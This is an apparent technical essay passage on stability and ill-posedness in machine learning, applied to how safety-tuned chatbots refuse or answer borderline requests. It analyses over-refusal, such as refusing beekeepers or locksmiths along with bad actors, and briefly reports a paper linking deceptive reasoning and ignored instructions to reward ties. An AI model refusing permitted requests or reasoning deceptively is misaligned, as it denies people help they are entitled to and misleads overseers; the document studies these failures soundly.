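The choice of λ in training thus limits how much the model's output can change between two inputs. For example, under the Gaussian kernel K(x, x′) = exp(−D²/2), where D is the ordinary distance between x and x′, two inputs 0.1 apart have a kernel distance of about 0.1. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, the model's output can differ between these two inputs by at most about 1 when λ = 0.01 and about 0.1 when λ = 1.

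The bound is only as useful as the kernel distance. As Fiedler notes, a kernel distance can be unrelated to the ordinary distance between inputs, and a Lipschitz kernel need not produce Lipschitz functions. For example, the kernel min(x, x′) on numbers between 0 and 1 never changes faster than its inputs, but its kernel distance is √|x − x′|, so inputs 0.0001 apart have a kernel distance of 0.01. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that no finite Lipschitz constant relates this kernel distance to the ordinary one. Functions built from min(x, x′) still can't jump, but they can be extremely steep over short distances. The paper also calculates the exact constant for several well-behaved kernels.

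### What carries over to deep networks

These theorems do not cover language models, which are trained to raise the probability of the correct next token rather than to reduce squared error. De Vito and colleagues explain that other measures of error generally lead to nonlinear problems, whose theory is much less developed. Deep networks also learn features during training, whereas a kernel method's measure of similarity is fixed in advance.

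*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) studies extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, and under squared error, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest norm. Training can therefore favor small norms even without an added penalty.

Even in this case, the guarantee of steadiness is weak. For two-layer networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, Bietti and Mairal prove that functions of norm 1 can be arbitrarily steep. Between two inputs of length 1 at a distance D, the output of such a function can change by at most √D + 2D. When D is 0.0001, this bound allows a change of about 0.01, a hundred times the distance. Real networks have finite width and lie outside the space, so they may not obey even this bound. Bietti and Mairal also consider it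 unclear whether state-of-the-art networks train in this regime. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses a related norm to control how much a real network's predictions vary, but relies on upper and lower bounds because the norm itself is too hard to compute.

The underlying difficulty does carry over. *Uncovering Scaling Laws for Large Language Models via Inverse Problems* (2025) acknowledges that many processes in language models, such as combining data, are many-to-one, so their inverses can be ambiguous. When several functions fit the data, the learner's preference determines which one it learns. In Bietti and Mairal's setting, that preference is strongly against fine detail. A component of size a adds a²/μ to the squared norm, where μ is the strength with which the kernel represents that component. At high frequencies, μ falls so fast that in ten dimensions,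 doubling a component's frequency without changing its size multiplies the amount it adds by about 1,000. Transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, may have a different preference, for functions that are insensitive to changes in single symbols, but they still need one.

### Preference tuning and the strength of its penalty

After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further to give the kinds of replies that people prefer. A reward model scores each reply to a prompt, and training raises the probability of replies with high scores.

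On its own, this objective is ill-posed. If two replies tie for the highest reward, any split between them is optimal, and the slightest change in the scores can move all the probability to one of them. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that the highest expected total reward changes gradually with the reward function, but the optimal behavior jumps where the best actions tie. It also proves that adding a bonus for randomness makes the optimal behavior a Lipschitz function of the reward, though replies become less predictable. The paper attributes deceptive reasoning and ignored instructions to such ties and to incomplete rewards, but this is an interpretation of other researchers' experiments, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

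Developers often use a related remedy, a penalty for departing from the starting model. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new reply probabilities are from the old ones. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximizing expected reward under a fixed limit on this divergence has a unique solution. The solution has the same form under a fixed penalty. The new probability of a reply is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

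For two replies a and b to the same prompt, the constant cancels:

ln(P(a)/P(b)) = ln(P₀(a)/P₀(b)) + (r(a) − r(b))/β,

where P₀ is the starting model and r the reward. The log-odds of the two replies are their starting log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose a model can either refuse or answer a borderline request, and before tuning it gives each reply a probability of 50 percent. For one wording of the request, the reward model scores both replies equally, so the tuned model still refuses half the time. For a paraphrase, the reward model happens to score the refusal 0.2 higher. If β = 0.1, the log-odds of refusal rise by 2 and the tuned model refuses 88 percent of the time. If β = 1, they rise by 0.2 and it refuses 55 percent of the time. As β approaches zero, the refusal rate for the paraphrase approaches 100 percent and the jump that Xu describes returns.

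A larger β reduces the effect of deliberate differences in reward as well as accidental ones. If the starting model refuses a dangerous request only 1 percent of the time, raising that rate to 50 percent requires a reward difference of 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. The penalty also doesn't remove differences in the starting log-odds between paraphrases, which the formula carries over in full to the tuned model, whatever the value of β.

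The formula is a theorem about an ideal optimum, in which training can set the probabilities for each prompt separately. Real training adjusts one set of weights for all prompts, learns from a limited sample and stops before reaching the optimum. A refusal can also be worded in thousands of ways, each with its own reward. However, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) obtains a solution of the same form even when each token depends on earlier ones.

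### Staying close to the starting weights

Developers can also penalize changes in the weights themselves. Latif, Dailey and colleagues did this in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), when they trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. Their method tries random variations of the weights and moves toward those that earn higher rewards. At each step it also moves the weights 0.5 percent of the way back to their starting values. This works much like Tikhonov's penalty, except that it pulls the weights toward their starting values instead of toward zero.

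Latif and colleagues prove that if the update directions have limited size, the anchor keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values, however long training lasts. If the rate of unsafe replies is a Lipschitz function of the weights, the change in that rate is bounded too. They call this result "not a safety certificate" because it limits improvement as much as deterioration. The starting model gave unsafe output in 15.4 percent of test replies, so a guarantee of staying near that rate is not reassuring. They also did not estimate either constant in the bound. The Lipschitz assumption fails under greedy decoding, where a small change in the weights can change a reply abruptly.

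On 200 test prompts with eight replies each, the unsafe rate fell to 9.9 percent with the anchor. Without the anchor it was 13.8 percent, not clearly different from the starting rate. The comparison covers only one trained model per method, so another training run might give different figures.

A KL penalty can give a bound with known constants, but only for the prompts it covers. An average divergence of 0.02 limits the change in the unsafe rate to 10 percentage points. Latif and colleagues trained a model with such a penalty and a safety instruction in the prompt, then tested it without the instruction, so the penalty did not bound the change in the ordinary chats used for the test. They also show that the weights can change a lot while barely increasing the KL divergence, in directions that hardly affect replies to the training prompts. These are weak directions like the one in the two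 equations, and replies to a different kind of prompt may depend on them heavily.

### What the theory predicts about rare distinctions

The theory suggests that a language model's behaviors will be fragile or smoothed away if they depend on distinctions that are rare or weakly represented in the training data.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a model should raise a score by e whenever an input has a certain feature, which appears in a share p of the training examples, and it has already learned everything else. The penalized error is then p(w − e)² + λw², where w is the learned adjustment, and the minimum is at

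w = e · p/(p + λ).

This is the filter factor again, with p in place of s². With λ = 0.01, the model learns 98 percent of the right adjustment for a feature that appears in half of the examples, but only 9 percent for one that appears in one example in 1,000. Without the penalty, it would learn both adjustments in full. But in a training set of 10,000 examples, the rare feature's adjustment would be an average over ten examples, so one wrong label would shift it by a tenth of that label's error. The same error would shift the common feature's adjustment by only a five-thousandth of its size.

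A beekeeper might ask a chatbot how to kill a diseased colony. If the safety training included thousands of requests about killing but only a few like this one, a strong preference for simple functions could lead the model to refuse the beekeeper along with everyone else who asks about killing. A weak preference would let the model treat the beekeeper differently, but the boundary between the two kinds of request would depend on the wording of those few examples, so a paraphrase could fall on the wrong side.

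The calculation holds for linear and kernel methods and extends to language models only by analogy. Rarity is also not the only factor, since a single well-chosen example restored the weak direction in the two equations. If a model has already learned in earlier training to represent beekeepers and poisoners very differently, a handful of safety examples may be enough.

If models drew rare distinctions as reliably as common ones, that would count against the prediction. A test has to look for both kinds of failure. A model that refuses every beekeeper has a flip rate of zero, so it would look steady if researchers measured only how often answers change under paraphrase. To detect smoothing, they need pairs of similar requests that call for different answers, in addition to paraphrases.

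## When the right behavior depends on facts the prompt barely shows

A locksmith and a burglar might both ask a chatbot how to open a certain model of safe without the code. The chatbot should answer only the locksmith, but their questions may differ by a few words or not at all. An AI agent has a similar problem when it can't tell whether a command will delete a real database or a test copy.

Inferring a fact that the prompt barely shows is an inverse problem. The hidden fact is the cause, the prompt is the observation, and the forward map is the process that leads a person in a particular situation to write a particular prompt. If two causes call for different behavior but produce nearly the same prompt, no model can respond accurately to both without its response changing sharply between the two prompts. The mathematics comes from medical imaging, where the causes are images and the observations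 are scanner readings.

### Why accuracy and stability conflict

Let A be the scanner's forward map and let Ψ be any rule that turns readings back into an image. Suppose Ψ recovers two images, x and x′, each to within η, and the readings for the two images differ by at most η. One can travel from x to its recovered version, then to the recovered version of x′, and finally to x′ itself. The direct route is never longer than this detour, so

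‖x − x′‖ ≤ η + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + η.

The recovered versions are therefore at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart, although the readings are at most η apart. If the images are more than 2η apart, Ψ must magnify the difference in the readings by at least

(‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/η.

For images at a distance of 1, this is 8 when η = 0.1, 98 when η = 0.01 and 998 when η = 0.001.

The same argument shows how stability limits accuracy. If the readings differ by 0.01 and Ψ has a Lipschitz constant of 50, its two outputs are at most 0.5 apart, so its error is at least 0.25 on one of the images. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, that error is at least 0.45. Always returning the image halfway between the two would give an error of 0.5 on each, which is only slightly worse.

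The derivation holds for any Ψ, so changing the architecture or training longer can't avoid the result. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) shows that if two training images differ in a way the scanner hardly registers, a network that reproduces both well has to be unstable. Driving the training error toward zero makes the instability worse.

### Details that the scanner can't see

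The kernel of a linear forward map is the set of changes to the image that leave the readings unchanged. It is often large, because a fast scan takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Two images that differ only by such a change give identical readings, so no rule, however unstable, can recover both.

Gottschling and colleagues showed this with a simulated MRI scan that collected only 20 percent of the usual measurements. They added two artificial details to an image of a brain, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse figure, and trained a network to recover the altered image from the measurements. The thumb had a clear effect on the measurements, but the Mickey Mouse lay in the kernel, so it had none. When they gave the network measurements of the same brain without either detail, it drew in the Mickey Mouse and left out the thumb.

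A false but realistic detail of this kind is called a hallucination, and even a stable network can produce one. Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L and reconstructs an image containing a certain detail to within δ, and the detail changes the readings by at most δ. Gottschling and colleagues prove that if the network is given the readings for the same image without the detail, even with added noise of size δ, its output is within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail. If L = 5 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.11, so the network will add almost all of a detail of size 1 to an image that lacks it.

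Instability can also produce false images without an attacker. In one experiment, random noise with an average of zero made a network called DeepMRI-net remove a real feature from a scan. In another, random noise made a network called AUTOMAP produce artifacts that a radiologist would easily notice. The second experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary noise, because the researchers centered the noise on disturbances computed to be as harmful as possible for a different image. They also prove that, under the conditions that make a rule unstable, random noise has a nonzero probability of causing large errors, though that probability may be tiny for the noise of a real scanner.

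Requiring realistic output worsens the conflict. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) prove that a deterministic method's Lipschitz constant must grow to infinity as its images get closer to both looking perfectly natural and perfectly matching the readings.

### How much an observation leaves open

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) extends this theory to nonlinear forward maps with added noise. Each observation has a feasible set, which contains every realistic cause that could have produced it with an allowed amount of noise. The set's diameter is the greatest distance between any two of its members. The worst-case kernel size is the largest such diameter over all possible observations.

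No method can have a worst-case error smaller than half the worst-case kernel size. For example, if two causes that are 1 apart can produce the same observation, any single answer must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

A stable method can still get details wrong. Suppose a method returns realistic images and, for some observation, its answer hardly changes whatever the noise. The feasible set of that observation has a member at least half the set's diameter away from this answer. If that member is the true cause, the method will keep returning a realistic image with the wrong details. Iagaru and colleagues prove a precise version of this, and point out that adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, doesn't protect against such errors. Shrinking the feasible sets requires changing the problem itself, for example by taking better measurements.

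They tested the theory on handwritten digits. They shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained three networks to restore them, each with a different size of noise in the small images (0, 0.3 or 0.6). The closest small images were about 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so the noise could make different digits indistinguishable. The researchers inspected the first 100 test images by eye and found no false details from the network trained without noise. The other two networks added false details, more often at the higher noise level. In one example, a 4 was restored as a 9. The training images for all three networks included no 1s, 3s or 4s, but the network trained without noise restored those digits well, so their absence alone doesn't explain the errors.

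### From scanners to prompts

Part of this theory applies exactly to language models. If the locksmith and the burglar send the same prompt and the model knows nothing else about them, it must answer both with the same probability, p. It wrongly refuses the locksmith with probability 1 − p and wrongly helps the burglar with probability p, so these two error probabilities add up to 1.

A similar limit holds when the two groups' wordings only partly overlap. Let P(w) be the share of locksmiths who would use the wording w, and Q(w) the share of burglars. If the model refuses w with probability r, that wording adds P(w)r to the rate of wrongly refused locksmiths and Q(w)(1 − r) to the rate of wrongly helped burglars. The sum of these two terms is at least the smaller of P(w) and Q(w). Adding up the smaller shares over all wordings gives the overlap between the groups, so the two error rates must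 sum to at least the overlap. If the overlap is 80 percent, a model that refuses 10 percent of locksmiths must help at least 70 percent of burglars. This limit applies to any model that sees only the prompt, although nobody knows the real overlap.

The magnification bound also holds for language models, given a distance between prompts and a distance between behaviors. The right behavior takes the place of the image, because the model has to respond properly but doesn't have to recover the user's intent. Suppose the probability of a full answer should be 1 for the locksmith and 0 for the burglar. If the model is within 0.1 of the right value for both, its probabilities for the two prompts must differ by at least 0.8. If the prompts differ only in the phrase "for a customer", those three words must produce the whole difference.

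Such a steep response is not automatically a fault, since the phrase may be good evidence. It becomes a fault when innocent differences in wording are just as large as the one that changed the response. A locksmith who leaves out "for a customer" is still a locksmith, but the omission can turn an answer into a refusal. The equivalent in imaging is noise, which engineers can often measure. This is only an analogy, because no one can say how much innocent wording varies or list every situation that might lie behind a prompt. Unlike a tumor, a burglar can also choose words to sound like a locksmith.

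The comparison with hallucinated details is even looser. A model trained to recognize the burglar's question may treat the locksmith as having the same intent, much as the network added the Mickey Mouse to an image without one. But the theorem about detail transfer applies to recovery from numerical readings, and no one has proved that safety training produces this error in language models.

The conflict disappears when the right behavior is the same for every cause in the feasible set. If an agent should ask for confirmation before deleting any database, it doesn't need to know whether the database is real. A designer can therefore avoid some of these problems by choosing rules that don't depend on hidden facts, though the agent will then ask for some unnecessary confirmations.

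### Should an unsteady model also be unsure?

A model that can't tell a locksmith from a burglar could at least avoid responding to either with great confidence. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a score based on this idea:

score = sensitivity − λ × entropy.

Sensitivity is how much the model's reply probabilities change, on average, when the prompt is varied slightly. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread over different replies, and λ sets its weight in the score. A positive score means the replies change more than the model's uncertainty would justify.

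Suppose a model refuses one wording 99 percent of the time and a paraphrase 1 percent of the time. If we measure the difference with KL divergence and set λ = 1, the sensitivity is 4.50 and the entropy is 0.06, giving a score of 4.45. If the refusal rates are 55 and 45 percent instead, the sensitivity is 0.02, the entropy is 0.69 and the score is −0.67. The score is therefore higher for a model that responds confidently to each wording but differently across them.

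The score does not detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model that refuses locksmiths and burglars alike 99 percent of the time scores −0.06, close to the stated ideal of zero. Hiremath and Hiremath define this failure separately as ambiguity collapse, in which an input has several plausible interpretations but the model's replies have low entropy. Detecting it requires knowing how ambiguous the input is, which they acknowledge can't be determined from the model's probabilities alone. Low entropy is also a poor sign of failure, because a model that always asked "Is this your safe?" would have low entropy while handling the ambiguity sensibly.

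Hiremath and Hiremath also present a theorem that uses the score to bound the risk under the worst small change to a prompt. The bound doesn't follow as written, because the proof replaces the largest change in the replies with the average change. The average can be much smaller, for example when a model is steady under 99 paraphrases of a prompt but fails badly on the hundredth.

### Ruling out some of the causes

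An ill-posed problem can become well-posed if we know enough about the possible causes. Tikhonov proved that the cause depends continuously on the observation if the forward map is continuous, no two possible causes give the same observation, and the set of possible causes is compact. Compactness means that any infinite sequence of causes in the set has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

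The proof is by contradiction. If continuity failed at x, there would be a sequence of causes whose observations approached that of x while the causes stayed away from x. By compactness, a subsequence would converge to another cause, x″. Because the forward map is continuous, x″ would have the same observation as x, which is impossible because no two causes share an observation.

Calculating a car's speed from its position shows how much this can help. The fast millimetre ripple that ruined the earlier calculation would require the car to accelerate at about 4 million metres per second squared. If we know the car never speeds up or brakes at more than 10 metres per second squared, two position records that stay within a millimetre of each other can differ in speed by at most 0.2 metres per second, except near their ends.

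For a chatbot, the analogous step is to restrict who can use it or what it can do. A company might offer a version only to licensed locksmiths, so that the question about the safe almost always has an innocent cause. This works only if the users really are locksmiths. If a burglar steals a locksmith's account, the model will help steadily and confidently. Tikhonov's theorem also doesn't limit how sharply the output can change with the input, so the restricted problem may still be badly ill-conditioned.

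### Returning a probability

A method can report how probable each cause is instead of naming a single one. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each cause before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the probability of the data under each cause to give the posterior, the updated probability of each cause.

As Latz (2019) recounts in *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems*, Andrew Stuart applied Hadamard's conditions to Bayesian inverse problems, treating the posterior as the solution and requiring it to be locally Lipschitz in the data. Latz requires only continuity, and proves that the posterior exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data for essentially any forward map, provided that the data are a finite list of numbers and Gaussian noise affects all of them. Under the same kind of noise, the ordinary problem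 of finding the cause is ill-posed whenever there is more than one candidate.

Imagine that a prompt provides one numerical clue, equal to 0 for a locksmith and 1 for a burglar, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If both kinds of user are equally common, the log-odds that the user is a burglar are

(clue − 0.5)/σ².

When σ = 0.5, raising the clue from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the probability from 45 to 55 percent. When σ = 0.05, the same change moves it from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. The posterior is continuous in both cases but gets steeper as the clue becomes more reliable. With no noise, Latz's general result no longer applies.

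A posterior doesn't violate the bound on accuracy and stability because it assigns probabilities to the possible causes instead of recovering the cause exactly. A probability of 50 percent can be the correct assessment of the evidence without determining who the user is. If the model must then either answer or refuse, a small change in the prompt can move the probability across the decision threshold and again cause a jump in behavior.

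The strength of the guarantee varies. *Complexity Analysis of Accelerated MCMC Methods for Bayesian Inversion* (2012) proves local Lipschitz continuity for one class of problems. *Well-Posed Bayesian Geometric Inverse Problems Arising in Subsurface Flow* (2014) shows that the kind of continuity one can prove depends on the prior and on how one measures the distance between posteriors.

Even when small changes in the data barely affect the posterior, small changes in the assumptions may affect it a lot. Björn Sprungk has shown that the posterior depends continuously on the prior under mild conditions, but becomes more sensitive to the prior as the data become more informative. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan found a more severe problem, which they call brittleness: if the data are precise enough, two sets of assumptions that are almost the same by common measures of distance can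 lead to opposite conclusions.

This brittleness could arise with prompts because their exact wording is precise data. Suppose one locksmith in a million and one burglar in a million would type a certain sentence. If both kinds of user are equally common, the probability that someone who types it is a burglar is 50 percent. If an additional one burglar in 10,000 would type it, the sentence is 101 times as likely to come from a burglar as from a locksmith, and the probability rises to 99 percent. Someone who studied a few thousand burglars' questions would probably not be able to tell which assumption was right.

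These theorems concern exact Bayesian calculations, which ordinary language models don't explicitly carry out. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, not for the user's possible intentions, so a 70 percent chance of refusal need not mean that the model assigns a 70 percent chance to bad intent.

### Asking or declining to answer

Asking the user a question adds an observation. In the terms of Iagaru and colleagues, this changes the forward problem and can shrink the feasible set. Asking "Do you have the owner's written permission?" will help if locksmiths and burglars tend to answer differently, but a burglar who knows the right answer can give it. A check that is harder to fake, such as a license number the software can look up, shrinks the set further.

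Declining to answer is a cruder way to avoid errors. *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is useless, so the difficulty is abstaining only when necessary. Common tests discourage even necessary abstention. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores a tenth of a point more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that evaluations based on accuracy reward unwarranted guessing in this way.

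### The consistent reasoning paradox

Sometimes a model can't avoid errors without abstaining, even though the question contains all the necessary information. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) proves this for some simple arithmetic problems. In one, a patient receives two treatments that deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and the task is to choose durations that give a total dose of 1 in the least total time.

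The solution is to use only the faster treatment. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should get the second treatment for 2 seconds. If the rates are equal, every split takes the same time, so the solution is not unique. The best choice also switches treatments as the rates cross, which makes the problem ill-posed at the tie.

A question can state the same rate in many ways, such as writing 1/2 or including a computer program that computes the number to any precision. Bastounis and colleagues prove that if each problem has only one permitted wording, some AI answers all of them correctly. But they also prove that any AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong on infinitely many questions, however much time and memory it has. They call the ability to answer equivalent wordings correctly "consistent reasoning". The paradox is that attempting it leads to errors on problems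 that a narrower AI can solve.

A question that refers to itself shows how this can happen. It describes each rate by a program that outputs 0.5000 and so on while running a copy of the AI on the same question. Because the AI always answers, the copy eventually does too. If the copy recommends only the first treatment, the programs make a later digit of the second rate larger. Otherwise, they make a later digit of the first rate larger, so the AI's recommendation is wrong in both cases. Such a question contains the AI's code, and Bastounis and colleagues show that, in the programming language MATLAB, some question on which the AI fails is at most 3,300 characters longer than that code.

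Adding a second program to check the answers doesn't solve the problem. Bastounis and colleagues prove that detecting the errors is strictly harder than solving the original problems, and that no randomized checker can be right more than half the time on every input.

An AI that is allowed to say "I don't know" can avoid the errors. It compares the two rates digit by digit until it finds a difference or reaches a time limit. If it finds a difference, it answers. Otherwise, it says "I don't know." It can solve any of these problems that has a single solution if the limit is long enough, but when the rates are equal it will always say "I don't know." It needs the limit because no program can determine in advance exactly which of these problems it could eventually solve.

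This theorem is about computer programs that accept questions of unlimited length, including questions in which programs describe the numbers. Bastounis and colleagues argue that any machine with human-level intelligence must accept such questions, since a person could scroll through a text of any length. But chatbots have a maximum prompt length. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a question that contained the whole model would far exceed its limit. Models may also fail on shorter questions, and the researchers show ChatGPT and Gemini getting some dosage problems wrong, but a few examples don't establish that the paradox is the cause. The theorem also doesn't imply that ordinary paraphrases cause trouble. ChatGPT correctly answered two differently worded questions about whether Lisa or John was taller.

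The proof shows that answering consistently across wordings can be harder than answering one standard wording accurately, so a good score on a fixed set of questions is weak evidence of consistency. It also means that more computing power cannot always replace the option of giving up.

### What the theory predicts about hidden facts

The theory predicts that when the right behavior depends on facts the prompt barely shows, a model will not be both accurate and stable. For example, it predicts that a chatbot that usually helps locksmiths and refuses burglars will often change its response when a locksmith rephrases the question. It also predicts that a chatbot whose responses rarely change under rephrasing will either help nearly everyone in both groups or refuse nearly everyone.

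Testing this requires measuring how visible the fact is without relying on the model under test. For example, researchers could ask people to guess from each prompt whether a locksmith or a burglar wrote it. If a chatbot were accurate and steady on prompts where people guessed no better than chance, the prediction would fail for that measure of visibility. The bound would still hold, so the prompts would have to contain clues that people had missed.

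Adding training data can help test this prediction separately from the earlier one about rare distinctions. A model that wrongly refuses beekeepers may improve after training on more of their requests, because their prompts mention bees. If locksmiths and burglars write the same prompts, more examples can teach the model how common each group is, but not which group sent a particular prompt.

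## Yes-or-no behaviors and the inputs near their boundaries

A chatbot that refuses some requests and answers others must switch from one to the other at some boundary, however gradually its internal scores vary. Training can move this boundary but can't remove it. How much this matters depends on how many ordinary requests lie near the boundary and how far rewording moves them.

### A system that decides has to jump

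A space is connected if every way of dividing it into two non-empty parts leaves one part containing a point that the other comes arbitrarily close to. A line is connected because, wherever one cuts it, the cutting point belongs to one piece and the other piece comes arbitrarily close to it. The space of embeddings for prompts of a given length is also connected, because it includes every blend of any two prompts.

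Any continuous function from a connected space to a set of separate options is constant. Suppose the options are "refuse" and "comply". Because nothing lies between them, continuity requires each input to have a surrounding region, perhaps a tiny one, where every input gets the same response. If the system refused some inputs and complied with others, it would therefore split the space into two parts, with no point in either part arbitrarily close to the other part. A connected space can't be split this way, so a continuous system must either refuse every input or comply with every input.

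A system that does both must therefore jump somewhere. This theorem applies to any language model whose behavior is deterministic and falls into one of a fixed set of options, whatever its design or training. It doesn't show where the jump is, and the jump could be at a blend of embeddings that no user can send.

### Chains of ordinary prompts

Prompts are discrete strings, and every rule is continuous on discrete strings, so strictly speaking the theorem does not constrain rules for text, but the practical problem remains. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot, "How can I read the messages on my 6-year-old's phone?" and it explains how, but it refuses when the same question is about a 36-year-old. Raising the age one year at a time leads from the first question to the second in 30 steps, and at least one of those steps must change the response. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues,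 2026) proves this stepwise version alongside a continuous theorem about filters that rewrite unsafe prompts.

Whether the jump is a fault depends on where it falls. A jump between ages 17 and 18 would reflect a legal difference in many countries, but a jump between 14 and 15 would mean that two parents with nearly the same question get opposite responses.

The argument works only if a chain of ordinary prompts connects one input to the other. Single-character edits can turn any text into any other, but most of the texts along the way are gibberish, and a jump in behavior there would affect nobody. There may be no sensible requests between asking for a soup recipe and asking for a stolen password, so a chatbot can treat the two differently without any user coming near the boundary.

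### Buridan's principle

The classic statement about decisions with a deadline is *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984). It is named after Jean Buridan, the medieval philosopher associated with the puzzle of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay.

Suppose one bale is at 0, the other is at 1, and the ass starts at x. Lamport assumes that its position a day later depends continuously on x, as the laws of physics suggest. An ass that starts at either bale stays there, so by continuity some starting points must leave it between the bales after a day. The same is true of any longer period, including one long enough for it to starve. In general, a continuous mechanism can't always make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time.

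Lamport's more modern example is a driver at a railroad crossing who must cross ahead of a train or wait. The driver could resolve to stop whenever he is unsure, but then he has to decide whether he is unsure, and that decision has its own boundary. Randomness doesn't help either. Vibrations can tip a ball off a knife edge, but they are just as likely to keep a ball on the edge when it would otherwise have fallen.

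Extra time helps when an input is near the boundary between yes and no. A computer circuit that checks a signal while it is still changing can get stuck with a wire at 2.5 volts, halfway between 0 for no and 5 for yes. If engineers give the circuit longer to settle, the probability that it is still stuck falls exponentially. Similarly, a driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop before choosing a side. He will never hit the tree, though he might sit in front of it for a long time. An AI agent that pauses before an irreversible action also accepts a possible delay to avoid acting before it has decided.

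A language model doesn't get stuck in this way, because it compares rounded numbers and the comparison always finishes, but its behavior jumps at the boundary. Lamport's other solution is to give up discreteness and allow answers in between, as when someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream takes half of each. A chatbot could give the parent of a teenager a partial answer, for example by explaining parental controls that the child can see but leaving out secret monitoring. Asking a clarifying question, however, adds a third option, which replaces one boundary with two. The jump at each boundary may then matter less to the user, but both jumps remain.

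### Unstable images and the size of the boundary

In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora (2023) apply the connectedness argument to image recognition. They call a classifier strict if it outputs a label, and stable if every image has a surrounding region with the same label. They prove that a strict classifier that uses two labels can be stable only if the space of images is disconnected. A classifier that outputs a probability can avoid the problem.

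This result proves only that unstable images exist. Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge that the practical question is how likely one is to encounter them, and they argue that this becomes less likely as image resolution rises. They reason that a small ball around a boundary image, even together with all its shifted and rotated copies, takes up a share of image space that shrinks toward zero. But a boundary contains infinitely many images, so the share taken up by the balls around all of them need not shrink toward zero. For example, a classifier might label an image "bright" if its average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. About 14 percent of images with random pixels are then within a straight-line distance of 0.05 from the boundary, whether they have a thousand pixels or a million.

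Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* that the ideal classifier may have jumps, and that a continuous network can't reproduce them without losing accuracy or robustness. Their theorem covers idealized spaces, and they accept that it doesn't rule out good continuous classifiers in general.

The number of real inputs near a boundary has to be measured. Neither argument can determine it, because photographs are nothing like random pixels and users don't type random strings.

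### How many inputs change sides

Suppose a model refuses whenever a score is above 0. The margin is the distance between an input's score and this threshold. If a rewording raises every score by 0.5, the only responses that change are those with scores between −0.5 and 0. If it lowers every score by 0.5, only those between 0 and 0.5 change. Suppose also that the density of scores at the threshold is 0.2 per unit, so that a narrow band there of width w contains a share 0.2w of all inputs. Either band then contains about 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of the inputs. If different inputs shift by different amounts, the same reasoning gives

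flip rate ≈ density of scores at the threshold × average size of the shift.

This approximation assumes that the density is roughly constant over a typical shift and that the shifts are unrelated to the scores.

The flip rate thus depends on the requests as well as the model. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. If the curve is centered on the threshold, the density there is 0.2, and shifts of 0.5 flip 10 percent of responses. If the center is 4 units away, the density at the threshold is 0.027, and the same shifts flip a little over 1 percent. A test on borderline requests and a test on everyday ones can give very different results for the same model.

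Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested the formula on 802 altered copies of 19 open language models, most of them made by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. A flip here is a change in the most probable next token, and the score is the top token's lead over the second in log-probability. This lead is never negative, so only shifts toward the boundary can cause a flip, and the formula needs an extra factor of one half. Across five collections of text, the typical flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate.

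### Random replies spread the change out

If the software picks replies at random, the probability of refusal can vary continuously with the score, but each user still gets either an answer or a refusal. Suppose a chatbot refuses the question about reading a child's messages 45 percent of the time for a 14-year-old and 55 percent of the time for a 15-year-old. If it always gave the more likely reply instead, it would answer every parent of a 14-year-old and refuse every parent of a 15-year-old. Randomness makes the extra year matter less, but two parents who send the same question about a 14-year-old get different responses 49.5 percent of the time.

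Randomness also does not reduce the total change across all prompts. Suppose the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score. A small shift in the score changes this probability by the size of the shift times the slope of the curve. The slope is greatest at the threshold and fades within a few units on either side. The area under the slope is exactly 1, because the probability rises from 0 to 1. If the density of scores is constant over those few units, the average change in probability is therefore the density times the shift, which equals the flip rate without randomness. With a density of 0.05 and shifts of 0.5, a fixed threshold reverses 2.5 percent of responses, while random replies change the probability of refusal by an average of 2.5 percentage points, spread over many more prompts.

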